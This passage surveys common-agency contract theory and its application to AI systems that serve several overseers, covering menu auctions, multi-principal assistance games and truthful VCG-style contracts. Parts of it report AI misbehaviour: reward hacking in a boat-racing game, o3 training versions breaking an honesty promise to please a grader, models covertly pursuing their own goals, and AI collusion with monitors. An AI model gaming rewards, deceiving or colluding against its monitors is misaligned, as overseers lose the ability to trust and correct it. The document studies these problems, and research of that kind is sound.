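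Since the agent cares only about the total it receives after each outcome, any principal can undo what another has done. If sales offers a bonus of 5 for fast replies, legal can impose a penalty of 5 for the same result. In equilibrium, no principal may want to alter the total. Let π stand for the probabilities of the outcomes, q for the principals' combined value in each outcome and y for the total payment. With J principals, the action and total payment y₀ that arise in equilibrium must maximise

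$$\pi \cdot (q - y) + (J - 1)\,\pi \cdot (y_0 - y)$$

among all the combinations the agent would accept, where the dot means an average weighted by the probabilities. Principals who cooperated would maximise the first term alone. The second term gives extra weight to savings on payments, so that each principal in effect compares only a share 1/J of the joint gain from a change with the change's full cost.

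The principals always induce the agent's action at the lowest possible total cost, but it may be the wrong action. Separate offers can achieve the cooperative result if the agent is risk-neutral, if it doesn't care which action it takes, or if the action it likes best is also the one the principals jointly prefer. In these cases, cooperating principals would lose nothing by being unable to see the action. Bernheim and Whinston prove that in other cases separate offers fall short of the cooperative result, if the agent responds smoothly to small changes in pay. Under some further conditions, the agent works too little.

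A risk-neutral agent solves the problem only if it can also bear losses. Suppose two departments each value a successful assistant at 10, and the developer can secure a probability e of success at a cost of 20e². The efficient probability is 50 per cent. Each department can promise the developer 10 for success and charge it a fixed fee. The developer weighs the full value of 20 against its cost and chooses 50 per cent, but it still owes the fees if the assistant fails. If the departments can pay only non-negative bonuses, the developer responds to a total bonus of b by choosing a probability of b/40. Departments that cooperated would offer 10 in total, for a probability of 25 per cent. Departments acting separately would offer 3.33 each, for a probability of about 17 per cent. If one department valued success at 16 and the other at 4, the second would pay nothing.

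In *Reform for Sale*, Lefebvre and Martimort (2023) find the same pattern in a model of lobbying where a politician's hidden effort affects whether a reform passes. With unrestricted payments, the interest groups' offers mirror their values and the result is efficient, but the politician has to compensate groups that the reform hurts. When payments cannot be negative, groups with the same aim rely on one another to pay, and those with little at stake drop out. Later researchers have bounded the welfare loss from such separate contracts.

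Bernheim and Whinston suggest that the principals could hire a risk-neutral intermediary. The principals offer payments to the intermediary, and only the intermediary contracts with the agent. This arrangement has an equilibrium that is as good as cooperation. A company could give this role to its purchasing office, but the arrangement fails if a department can still make private deals with the developer.

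### Menus in place of reports

A developer may also have private information, such as its costs. Under the revelation principle, a single principal could simply ask for this information, but the principle fails when there are several principals. Pavan and Calzolari (2010) explain that what the agent wants from one principal depends on its contracts with the others as well as on its own type, meaning its costs or tastes. A developer might accept a demanding contract from legal if sales wants little work, but refuse it if sales has already booked most of the developer's staff. A contract based only on the developer's reported costs cannot take this into account.

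Legal could also ask what sales has offered. But the sales contract might depend on what legal offers, so fully describing either contract would require describing the other, without end. Larry Epstein and Michael Peters proved in 1999 that a language rich enough to describe such contracts exists, but it is too complex for practical use.

Peters, in 2001, and David Martimort and Lars Stole, in 2002, found a simpler approach in which each principal offers a menu of contracts and lets the agent choose. Menus can produce every equilibrium outcome that more elaborate mechanisms can. The developer's choice from legal's menu reflects both the developer's costs and what sales has offered, so legal doesn't need to ask about either.

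This menu theorem does not specify which contracts a principal should offer. Pavan and Calzolari therefore restore a limited form of reporting, in which the agent tells each principal its type and the contracts it is choosing with the others. This avoids the endless regress because the agent describes only the contracts it selects, not everything on offer. The method covers equilibria in which nobody randomises and the agent's choice from one menu depends only on what affects its payoff. It does not cover, for example, equilibria in which an indifferent agent bases its choice on contracts it rejected from another principal's menu.

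Finding the menus remains hard because each principal's best menu depends on all the others. In *Decomposing Common Agency*, Feng (2026) breaks the task into single-principal problems. For each contract a principal might offer, Feng calculates the most that each type of agent could get by combining it with something from the rivals' menus. The principal then designs its menu as if these amounts were the agent's own preferences. The separate solutions form an equilibrium if the agent can break ties in a way that suits every principal at once, and Feng gives an example in which it cannot. If the agent is never indifferent, the method finds every equilibrium except those that rely on menu items nobody chooses, which may deter a rival from changing its menu. The main results also require that each principal cares only about its own contract and the agent's type. That condition fits hospitals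 that each order a separate tool from one developer better than it fits departments that share an assistant.

The menu theorem assumes that the agent's choice settles what each principal must do. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (Han and Xiong, 2023) shows that the theorem can fail when principals keep some discretion. In one example, two principals each choose 0 or 1, and the agent shares the first principal's interests. If both choose 1, each gets 1. If the first chooses 0 and the second chooses 1, the first gets 8 and the second loses 8. If the second chooses 0, both get nothing. With ordinary menus, the second principal cannot safely offer 1, because the first could then commit to 0 and the agent would choose 1 from the second's menu, making the second lose 8. But if the second can see the first's contract before making its final choice, it can answer a commitment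 to 0 with 0. The first then has no reason to deviate, and both choose 1.

### An experiment with false reports

Several of these theories assume that agents report truthfully what they know about the principals' offers. In *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents*, Han and Leal (2024) tested this assumption in a laboratory with groups of two principals and two agents. Each agent had two possible actions. Each principal announced two payment schedules for the agents, one for normal use and one that applied if both agents reported that the other principal had abandoned its announced terms. If the agents' reports to a principal disagreed, that principal paid them nothing. After seeing all the announcements, a principal could keep its terms or replace them with a single schedule that did not depend on the reports. The principals never saw each other's final offers, but the agents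 did.

The agents could therefore gain by jointly accusing an innocent principal if the other principal paid more under the schedule meant for punishment. Each agent had to send its message without seeing the other's. Han and Leal used two games, one with a single efficient outcome and one in which the efficient outcomes coincided with individually selfish ones. People played the agents in some sessions, and in others a computer played them and always reported truthfully.

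In the sessions with human agents, both reports were true in 67.3 per cent of cases. Of the agents, 29.4 per cent never lied and another 14.7 per cent lied less than a tenth of the time. But in a statistical model that accounted for incentives and differences between groups, the average predicted probability that both agents would lie rose from about 9 per cent at the start to just under 20 per cent by the end. It reached nearly 40 per cent in many groups and stayed below 5 per cent in some truthful ones. Joint lies were more likely when the gains from lying were larger. Agents also found it hard to lie together successfully, and those in groups that did so at least once earned about 8 per cent less than those in groups that never did.

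Efficient outcomes were the most common with both human and computer agents. The high rate of honesty is harder to interpret, because if only one agent lied, both lost their pay from that principal, so an agent willing to lie needed a partner who would lie too. The growth in joint lies suggests that some pairs learned to trust each other to lie. Participants were also reporting what other people had offered, not what they valued themselves, so the results are weak evidence of whether overseers would reveal their own preferences.

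### When the principals' own values are private

Private information distorts offers even when nobody has to report anything. Martimort and Stole (2015), in *Menu Auctions and Influence Games with Private Information*, study an agent whose costs are private. Suppose a developer's cost per unit of work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and two departments each value a unit at 8. A department that raises its offer to get more work from a developer with a cost of 3 also ends up paying more to developers with lower costs, so it makes its offer as if the unit were worth 3 less. Together, the two departments act as if a unit were worth 10 instead of its true value of 16. If they bargained as one, they would make the deduction only once and act as if it were worth 13. Martimort and Stole compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people acting separately overuse a shared resource.

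Overseers with private preferences are closer to the contributors that Martimort and Moreira (2009) study. Each contributor privately knows how much it would pay for a public good and offers a schedule of contributions to the agent that produces it. The agent sees all the schedules, so it knows more than any one contributor about what the others will pay. If the developer already has a generous offer from support, it needs less from legal, but legal doesn't know this. Legal therefore lowers its offer for additional work to try to exploit what the developer knows. In every equilibrium in which offers reveal the contributors' values, the outcome is inefficient when judged with all the values known. Even by a weaker standard, which takes private information as given, the outcome is efficient only for special distributions of values.

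In 2019, Ron Lavi and Elisheva Shamash returned to the idea behind Vickrey's and Clarke's payments. Under their VCG contracts, each principal's payment to the agent depends on all the principals' reports, whereas in a menu auction each principal pays its own offer. Lavi and Shamash assumed that the principals fully know the agent's action. In the choice between two styles, the Clarke rule again sets legal's payment to the developer at 3 and support's at zero, so legal no longer has to guess how much support will contribute. The developer receives 3 in total instead of the 5 it would earn from truthful offers in a menu auction.

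The departments have to accept a common rule before they report, which separate offers did not require. They also have to be able to check that the developer has delivered the cautious style before they pay for it. If they could see only the number of customer complaints, they could not tell whether a bad month was due to careless work or bad luck.

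## 2018–2026: AI systems that serve several people

Contracts that pay for results have another weakness, which is that nobody can foresee every result that will matter. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, face the same problem when they train a system. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would fix the agent's pay for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because people cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort and courts cannot verify some facts, and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points scored in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets collecting points without finishing the race.

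A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path, but a human worker with the same contract will walk around it because she expects that a court or her employer would penalize her, or that she would feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will also need to predict what a community would condemn, which differs from learning one person's preferences.

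They also draw on an economic result about agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. For example, teachers paid by test scores neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a weaker bonus can work better. The same problem can arise when an assistant serves several overseers. A sales team can count orders, but a legal team cannot count lawsuits that never happened, so an assistant trained on measurable results will tend to favour sales.

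Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note a limit to the comparison between workers and AI systems. A worker has interests before signing a contract, whereas an AI system's goals come from its designer, so a conflict arises only when the stated reward differs from what people value. The two authors call a system weakly strategic if it scores well on the stated reward at people's expense, and strongly strategic if it would manipulate people or rewrite its own reward.

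### Teaching a robot that serves several people

In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's payoff, which it must learn from her behaviour, so she benefits from teaching it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the model to N people with different payoffs. The robot tries to maximise a combination of their payoffs, such as the sum, but each person cares only about her own and may gain by misleading the robot.

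In one version of the game, each person first demonstrates how she would do a task, and the robot then acts on what it has inferred. Her total payoff is

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{value of her own demonstrations}) + (1-\alpha) \cdot (\text{value of the robot's behaviour})$$

The weight α grows with the number of demonstrations she gives and shrinks with the number of times the robot acts. When α is small enough, a demonstration is little more than a vote, so Gibbard's theorems apply and only trivial rules give everyone a dominant strategy.

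Common learning methods are easy to manipulate. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most likely. The robot then behaves so that its features, such as how often it visits each kind of place, match the average of the demonstrations. If there are N people, one who wants the average to be f and expects the others' features to add up to S therefore does best to demonstrate something as close as possible to Nf − S. Support did the same on the scale of caution when it reported 3 × 4 − (9 + 2) = 1 to get an average of 4. A second paper from the same year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that a person can find such a demonstration in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection.

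Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a five-by-six grid with three features and 40 time steps. The second of two people valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person valued only the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person valued only the third feature, the second did better with a misleading demonstration. The test shows that manipulation can benefit the person doing it, but two cases are too few to show how often it does.

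### The bandit apprentice game

Another version is based on the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice among slot machines. Each person knows what each of M options is worth to her, and her values add up to 1. In each round, the robot either lets one person choose an option or chooses one itself. It sees which option a person picks but not how much she gains from it.

Even when people are honest, their choices may give the robot too little information. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person ever picks it. A robot that watches one person's perfect choices and then copies them loses nothing, but Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people its losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

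The game does discourage lying, because a person who picks the wrong option has to live with it for that round. Suppose everyone gets T turns before the robot makes one final choice. A person's favourite is worth R and her next-best option is worth Δ less. If she picks her favourite in less than a share γ of her turns, she loses more than (1 − γ)TΔ, and influencing the final choice cannot gain her more than R. She therefore does better by being honest throughout if

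$$T > \frac{R}{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}$$

For the first person above, R is 0.6 and Δ is 0.2. With more than 30 turns, she cannot benefit from picking her favourite less than 90 per cent of the time.

The robot can treat each person's most frequent choice as her vote and adopt the option with the most votes. To change her vote, a person would have to misrepresent her preferences in about half of her turns. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy if the number of turns, T, exceeds 2C/ε, where each person values her favourite option at less than C and prefers it to her next-best option by more than ε. If C is 0.7 and ε is 0.1, 15 turns are enough. The voting theorems do not rule this out, because they apply only when a ballot affects the voter solely through the result of the vote.

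In the two-person example, neither person votes for the middle option, even when both vote honestly. To learn more, the robot can reward each person only for options she has not picked before. Impatient people then pick options in order from favourite to least favourite, which reveals their full ranking. Each time someone picks an option in place t, the robot gives that option 1/t points. With a probability of one-half, it makes its final choice at random in proportion to the points. Otherwise it stops earlier and picks any option with equal probability. In the worst case, the highest possible welfare exceeds the expected welfare by a factor that grows no faster than √(M log M). This bound still allows considerable inefficiency. In the example, the middle option is the efficient one, but it gets 1 point while each of the others gets 1.33, so it is the least likely to be chosen.

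### Making misleading demonstrations costly

Fickinger and colleagues generalise the idea in their second paper. They call a mechanism *collegial* if people obtain a large enough part of their rewards through their own actions. Person i chooses a demonstration τᵢ to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,[R_i(\text{robot's behaviour})]$$

where β measures how much the direct consequences of her demonstration matter compared with what the robot does later. If all rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, their theorem states that every mechanism gives each person a dominant strategy when β > M. If rewards can be fractions, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ now stands for the smallest gap between anyone's highest reward and a lower one.

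In a task with a single step, a person who gives a demonstration worse than her best one loses at least β, and the robot's response can be worth at most M to her, so she has no reason to do this if β > M. But M limits the reward for only one step. If a task has T steps and their rewards add up, the robot's behaviour can be worth as much as TM, and the same argument needs β > TM. A person with two equally good demonstrations can also choose between them strategically without losing anything.

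A smaller β still helps. Suppose three voters choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. A voter can gain by lying when the other two split between her second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, so she gains by switching to her second choice if she values it at more than 1/3. With β = 1, she also loses the difference in value between her first and second choices. A voter with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would gain 0.07 from the outcome but lose 0.1 directly, so she stays honest. The share of possible value sets for which a voter can gain by lying falls from one-third to one-ninth. In a grid simulation where one person was always honest, the other had an incentive to be honest once β exceeded 100, and total welfare then rose significantly.

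The method needs no money, but its condition is hard to meet in AI training. If M is 9, a department must value its own work during the demonstrations more than nine times as much as everything the assistant does afterwards. But developers usually train an assistant so that it will do most of the work. A hired rater who compares answers she will never use has a β of zero.

In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from tweets, to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because the pranksters would have had something to lose. But people using work accounts would also take a risk by expressing an honest preference that their employer dislikes. A Clarke payment depends on the loss to the other participants, whereas a naturally occurring penalty, such as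 an employer's disapproval, may be unrelated to that loss.

### Training as common agency

Common agency can describe AI training in two ways.

| Common agency | Payment as training reward | Payment as money or resources |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The policy, meaning the model's probabilities for its answers | How the system does a job, including how much computation it uses |
| Outcome | The behaviour that overseers observe | The results of the job |
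| Payment | A score that changes the model | Money, computing time or access to tools |
| Cost to the principal | None for the score itself | The amount paid |
| Assumption about the agent | Training finds a policy that scores well | The agent wants the payment, understands the terms and can act on them |

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) treats reward as payment in a contract between one principal and a language model. The contract consists of an action and a reward function, and the language model implicitly accepts or rejects it. A language model in training cannot actually refuse, so the agent's participation condition has little meaning here.

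A more serious difference is that principals in Bernheim and Whinston's models pay the agent themselves, so they offer only as much as its response is worth to them. An overseer can give a high training score without paying anything, so nothing stops it from exaggerating its scores as far as the rules allow.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds this cost into its model. The principals are J objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which steer a finished language model as it writes. Each objective offers an incentive for every possible next word or word fragment, up to its own weighted score. It chooses its incentives to maximise the average of its score minus its incentive. The total incentive changes the language model's original probabilities by the same formula as the reward in RLHF, with a penalty weight τ in place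 of λ.

Chen and colleagues prove that there is a unique equilibrium policy, which maximises the total weighted score minus J times a penalty for departing from the original model. This penalty equals the smallest expected payment that would produce the policy, so the result matches Bernheim and Whinston's finding that separate principals weigh only 1/J of the joint gain against the full cost. Suppose two principals' objectives each score a hedged answer at 3 and a blunt one at 0, the original model is equally likely to give either, and τ is 1. Adding the scores makes the hedged answer 99.8 per cent likely. If the principals pay for influence, the probability is 79 per cent when they cooperate and 63 per cent when they act separately.

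In a test on 1,000 prompts with a seven-billion-parameter model, the method scored 261 on a measure of the range and quality of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, against 114 for the best rival method. With three objectives and a different model, it scored 7.26 against 7.17. These experiments do not test honest reporting, because the reward models are known and nobody reports a private preference. They also do not test the language model's motives, because a program computes the model's response from the formula.

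### Whether a trained model pursues reward

If the agent is a firm that runs an AI system, assuming that it wants money is as safe as for any other firm. If the agent is the model itself, training may produce a policy that scores well, which is an assumption behind the formula for the best policy in RLHF. But that doesn't imply that the model represents the reward and adapts its behaviour to get more of it when the terms change.

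Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the second claim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They further trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's answers) rewarded one behaviour while users or the developer preferred the opposite, and the other set reversed these preferences. If the copies then behave differently in line with the grader's supposed preferences, the model responds to what it believes earns reward. When the researchers deliberately trained models to please the grader, users or the developer's leadership, the method correctly identified whom each model was serving.

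Researchers tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

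The late version of o3 thus behaved much like an agent that responds to payment, at least on this task, while the earlier version did so only weakly. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, mostly in coding, and stress that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. A contract would work best on a reward-seeking model, but developers are trying to avoid such models. Højmark and colleagues consider them dangerous because they have no reason to behave well when nobody is grading them.

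### Arguments over paying an AI system

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue for the analogy in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. A language model that works for a supervisor may have read material the supervisor has not, its parameters are hard to interpret, and its reasoning may be hidden. They also cite experiments in which models covertly pursued goals of their own. Hidden information and conflicting goals, the two conditions that principal-agent theory requires, are good reasons to monitor a model, but they do not show that it would respond to pay.

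*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) offers some experimental support. In each round, a principal offered an agent one of 21 shares of the proceeds, and the agent worked on mathematics problems using one of two small language models. After 3,000 rounds, the principal had settled on a share close to the theoretical optimum. But the agent had already learned to respond optimally to such contracts, so the experiment tests whether a principal can find the right contract, not whether an ordinary model would respond to it.

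*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that AI agents, like human managers, make decisions that diverge from what their principals would have chosen. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. It may also act on a vendor's web page that its principal never sees. But incentive pay, the usual remedy for human managers, "has no purchase" on AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that the problem is often competence instead of motivation. A bonus will not improve a customer service system that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case. Giving an AI system financial interests could even create the conflict that incentives are supposed to resolve.

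These objections apply to paying the system itself, not to paying the firm that runs it or charging overseers for influence over its training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) takes a middle position and treats responsiveness as something to measure for each system, since a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. Even a responsive system may misjudge which action will earn the payment, so in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) the principal tries out contracts to learn how the agent thinks its environment works, then calculates the cheapest contract that will still guide it.

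### The Alignment Project's questions for economists

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks economists for help through the Alignment Project, an international research fund. According to its agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the fund has more than £15 million and backing from governments, companies, venture capital and philanthropists. The agenda covers four areas.

Besides mechanism design, AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers questions about information design, bounded rationality and collusion. The information design questions concern what a strategic AI system would choose to reveal. Economic models usually treat the preferences of the person sending information as fixed, but developers can retrain an AI system in response to what it reveals, which may give it a reason to hide its aims. The bounded rationality questions concern how limits on computation and reasoning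 would change the behaviour of powerful systems. The collusion questions include, for example, collusion between an AI system and the AI that monitors it.

The questions on mechanism design are closest to contracts. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that paying an agent a fixed share of the proceeds is optimal when the principal does not know every action the agent could take. His result assumes that none of those actions, such as sabotage, could severely harm the principal. AISI wants to know which mechanism is best without that assumption, when reducing the risk of harm may also make the system less useful.

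AISI frames these mechanism-design questions as a game between one human principal and one AI agent. The larger groups in its agenda are groups of AI systems. The agenda includes no questions about several principals with private preferences, or about how to keep them honest with one another.

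## 2021–2023: truthful contracts when the agent's effort is hidden

AISI's agenda does not cover the case of several principals with private preferences. Lavi and Shamash, with Tal Alon and Inbal Talgam-Cohen, took up that case in a 2021 paper, published in final form in *Operations Research* in 2023. Lavi and Shamash had designed their earlier VCG contracts for principals who know what the agent has done, and the new paper dropped that assumption.

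Results are only uncertain evidence of hidden effort. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which one action costs the agent 1 and is equally likely to produce a result worth 1 or 7 to the principal. Another action costs 2 and produces the better result five times in six. The poorer result is three times as likely under the first action, so a principal who sees it may suspect that the agent chose that action, but she cannot be sure.

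Contract design usually aims to make an agent work, and mechanism design usually aims to make people report honestly. When several principals have private values, both aims matter, and they interact because the principals' reports determine what the agent earns for each result.

### The model

The agent chooses from a finite list of actions. Everyone knows what each action costs the agent, how likely it makes each outcome, and the range of valuations each principal might have. Only the principal herself knows her actual valuation. Everyone sees the outcome, but only the agent knows which action it took.

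The payment rule is public from the start. The principals report at the same time, and the agent sees the reports before it acts. Principal i later pays the agent tᵢ(b, o), where b is all the reports and o is the outcome. All parties care only about their average gains. If two actions pay the agent equally well, it chooses the one with the higher declared welfare, meaning welfare calculated from the reports. Dütting and colleagues defend this kind of assumption by arguing that a tiny change in pay would break the tie anyway.

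Shops that promise to match a competitor's price already use payments that depend on other people's offers. Alon and colleagues expect computerised platforms to make such rules easier to run. A freelancing platform, for example, controls how prices are set between freelancers and clients. A company that hosts a shared AI system could play the same role.

Suppose the legal, support and sales departments judge their assistant each month, and a good month is one with few complaints. The developer can test its updates carefully, which costs it 16 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars) and gives an 80 per cent chance of a good month, or work quickly at no cost, which gives a 30 per cent chance. Legal values a good month at 20, and support and sales value it at 10 each. A bad month is worth nothing to anyone. Welfare is 0.8 × 40 − 16 = 16 with careful work and 0.3 × 40 = 12 with quick work,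 so careful work is efficient here, as it is whenever the departments' values for a good month add up to more than 32.

### Why paying one's own bid fails

In most earlier work, each principal pays exactly what she bid for the outcome that occurs. Alon and colleagues call this a first-price contract and give two examples of how badly it can work.

In the first, ten principals face an agent with three actions, each of which always leads to a different outcome. Suppose the actions cost 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Eight principals each value the first outcome at 1, another values the second at 1.1, and the last values the third at 1.2. If the last two principals bid their full values and the other eight bid nothing, the agent can earn 1 after costs from either the second or the third action, and takes the third. None of the eight can profitably change this alone, because she would need to bid more than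 1 for an outcome worth 1 to her. Welfare in this equilibrium is 1, but the first action would have produced 8. With n principals the ratio is 1 to n − 2, which tends to zero as n grows.

This loss occurs because the eight principals fail to coordinate, which can also happen to bidders in a menu auction. They would have won if each had bid 0.13. Hidden effort does not contribute to the loss, since each outcome reveals the action that produced it.

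The second example has only one principal, so nobody has to coordinate. In a version with two actions, the principal values failure at 2 and success at 4.5. She must bid at least 2 for each outcome because everyone knows she values every outcome at 2 or more. The agent can do nothing and succeed 40 per cent of the time, or spend 1 and succeed for certain. Welfare is 3 if the agent does nothing and 3.5 if it works. Working raises the chance of success by 0.6, so the principal has to bid 1.67 more for success than for failure to cover the agent's cost of 1. She would then pay 3.67 and keep 0.83. If she bids 2 for both outcomes, the agent does nothing and she keeps 1, so she prefers the agent to do nothing.

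Alon and colleagues extend this to any number of actions. Each further action raises welfare by almost 1, but the bonus needed to induce it always leaves the principal with less than 1, so she induces the least efficient action in every equilibrium. With q actions, even the best equilibrium therefore achieves at most (q + 1)/(2q − 1) of the optimal welfare. This bound is 58 per cent with ten actions and 51 per cent with a hundred, and it approaches half as q grows. Alon and colleagues do not know whether other examples are worse.

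Both problems affect the three departments. The developer works carefully only if the bonuses for a good month add up to 32. Legal can get 0.3 × 20 = 6 from quick work without paying a bonus, so it will pay at most 12.5 to get careful work, which would leave it 0.8 × (20 − 12.5) = 6. Support and sales will pay at most 6.25 each. The three limits add up to 25, which is less than 32, so no equilibrium leads to careful work. Merging the departments would not help, because a single owner would keep 12 from quick work without a bonus but only 0.8 × (40 − 32) = 6.4 from careful work.

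### Contracts that keep the principals honest

Let W_a(b) be the declared welfare of action a, and let a*(b) be the action for which it is highest. Let W_a(b₋ᵢ) be the same sum without principal i's value but still with the agent's full cost subtracted. Alon and colleagues define an incomplete-information VCG (IIVCG) contract by two conditions. For all possible reports, the agent's pay makes a*(b) its best choice, and principal i's expected payment under that action is

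$$\mathbb{E}[t_i(b,o)] = h_i(b_{-i}) - W_{a^*(b)}(b_{-i})$$

where hᵢ depends only on the other principals' reports. This is the Groves payment again, except that it now holds on average over the outcomes and treats the agent's cost as part of the others' welfare. A principal whose report leads the agent to a costlier action therefore pays the extra cost, less whatever the other principals gain. Moving the developer from quick to careful work costs 16 and raises the combined value for support and sales by 0.5 × 20 = 10, so legal must pay 6 more on average for careful work. For support or sales, the difference is 16 − 15 = 1.

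The proof of truthfulness follows from the formula. Principal i's expected utility is her true expected value minus the expected payment, which equals

$$W_{a^*(b)}(b_{-i}, v_i) - h_i(b_{-i})$$

where vᵢ is her true valuation. As with Groves payments, she cannot change the second term, and an honest report leads the agent to maximise the first.

Reporting honestly remains a department's best choice even if the others lie. Suppose support and sales understate their values, reporting 3 each. Careful work would now cost legal 16 − 3 = 13 more than quick work but bring it only 10 more in value. If legal reports honestly, the declared total is 26 and the agent does quick work, so legal has no reason to inflate its report. The company still loses welfare because it acts on false reports from the other two departments.

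Alon and colleagues consider this a major advantage over first-price contracts, under which the principals in effect have to bargain over who pays how much. But the guarantee depends on the agent responding to its pay as predicted. If the developer ignored its incentives and always worked quickly, legal could pay for careful work it never received.

With a single principal, the formula reduces to a fixed amount plus the agent's cost. In the example with an idle agent, one such contract has a fixed amount of 2. When the principal reports her true values, the contract sets payments of 3 for success and 1.33 for failure. The agent works, and she pays 3 and keeps 1.5, which is 50% more than she kept under the first-price contract. She no longer gains by bidding low because her bid affects which action the agent takes but not what she pays for that action.

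### Why only this family works

Alon and colleagues also prove the converse, that any truthful contract that always leads the agent to maximise declared welfare belongs to the IIVCG family. For any such contract, they define hᵢ as principal i's expected payment plus the others' welfare. The payment formula then holds by definition, but hᵢ might still depend on principal i's own report.

To rule this out, we can draw a straight line between any two of her possible valuations. These form a convex set by assumption, so every point on the line is also a possible valuation. If hᵢ were lower at one point than at a neighbouring point, a principal with the neighbouring valuation could save the difference by reporting the first. But the agent might then choose an action that lowers welfare given her true values. Since the contract is truthful, hᵢ can differ between neighbours by no more than this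 loss of welfare.

The loss is small because two nearby reports lead to different actions only when those actions are almost equally good. For legal, the action changes only when its report crosses 12, where the total reaches 32. If we move along the line in steps of 0.1, a lie that crosses that point loses at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and steps of 0.01 reduce this to 0.005. In general, the sum of the losses along the line shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter, so hᵢ must be the same at both ends. Alon and colleagues take this last step from a lemma that Holmstrom proved in 1979 for his uniqueness theorem.

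The theorem leaves hᵢ open. Clarke sets it to the highest declared welfare that the other principals could reach without principal i. Without legal, quick work would be best, with a welfare of 6. Careful work gives support and sales a welfare of 0.8 × 20 − 16 = 0, so legal pays 6 − 0 = 6 on average. By the same calculation, support and sales each pay 9 − 8 = 1.

### From average payments to payments for each outcome

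These averages do not yet tell the developer what it will earn in a good or a bad month. If legal paid a flat 6 and the others a flat 1 each, all three averages would be right, but the developer would collect 8 whatever it did and would work quickly. The definition rules out flat fees by its first condition but gives no formula for the payments themselves. Alon and colleagues therefore prove that a contract belongs to the family exactly when its payments have the form

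$$t_i(b,o) = h_i(b_{-i}) - W_{a^*(b)}(b_{-i}, w_i) + w_i(o)$$

Here wᵢ is a schedule of non-negative amounts, one for each outcome, and the second term treats this schedule as if it were principal i's valuation. The schedules can depend on the reports, but together they must make a*(b) the agent's best choice. Once the reports are in, only the last term varies with the outcome, so it alone affects what the agent does. When we average over the outcomes, the schedule's expected value is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. The principals' average payments therefore don't depend on how strongly the contract rewards success.

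Alon and colleagues show that every contract in the family has this form by splitting each payment into a part that varies with the outcome and a part that does not. They shift the varying part so that its lowest value is zero, which gives the schedule. The condition on the average payment then determines the rest.

The table shows what the developer receives under three sets of schedules if the departments' average payments for careful work are 6, 1 and 1. A negative amount means the developer pays the departments.

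| Scheduled amounts for a good month (legal, support, sales) | Total in a good month | Total in a bad month | Average under careful work | Developer's gain from careful instead of quick work, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −16 |
| 16, 8, 8 | 14.4 | −17.6 | 8 | 0 |
| 20, 10, 10 | 16 | −24 | 8 | 4 |

Flat payments give the developer no reason to work carefully. The second set makes it indifferent between working carefully and not, and the tie goes to careful work, which is the efficient action. The third set makes it clearly prefer careful work. The departments could divide the 32 in the second set differently without changing the developer's incentive or anyone's average payment.

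### A contract modelled on the Clarke payment

The third row of the table is an example of what Alon and colleagues call an auction-inspired contract. It combines Clarke's choice of hᵢ with schedules that equal the principals' own reports:

$$t_i(b,o) = \max_a W_a(b_{-i}) - \max_a W_a(b) + b_i(o)$$

The schedules automatically give the agent the right incentive, because an agent who receives everyone's reported value for the outcome, plus or minus a fixed amount, does best to choose the action with the highest declared welfare. Dütting and colleagues likewise note that, with a single principal, an agent who receives the whole value of the result chooses the efficient action. An auction-inspired contract therefore exists for any set of actions, costs and probabilities. In the journal version, Alon and colleagues state that every common agency setting has a truthful contract that maximises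 welfare.

On average, each principal makes her Clarke payment. In any month, she pays her reported value for the outcome minus a rebate, which equals the amount she adds to the highest declared welfare. Legal raises that welfare from 6 to 16, so its rebate is 10. It pays 20 − 10 = 10 in a good month and receives 10 in a bad one. Support and sales each have a rebate of 16 − 9 = 7, so each pays 3 in a good month and receives 7 in a bad one.

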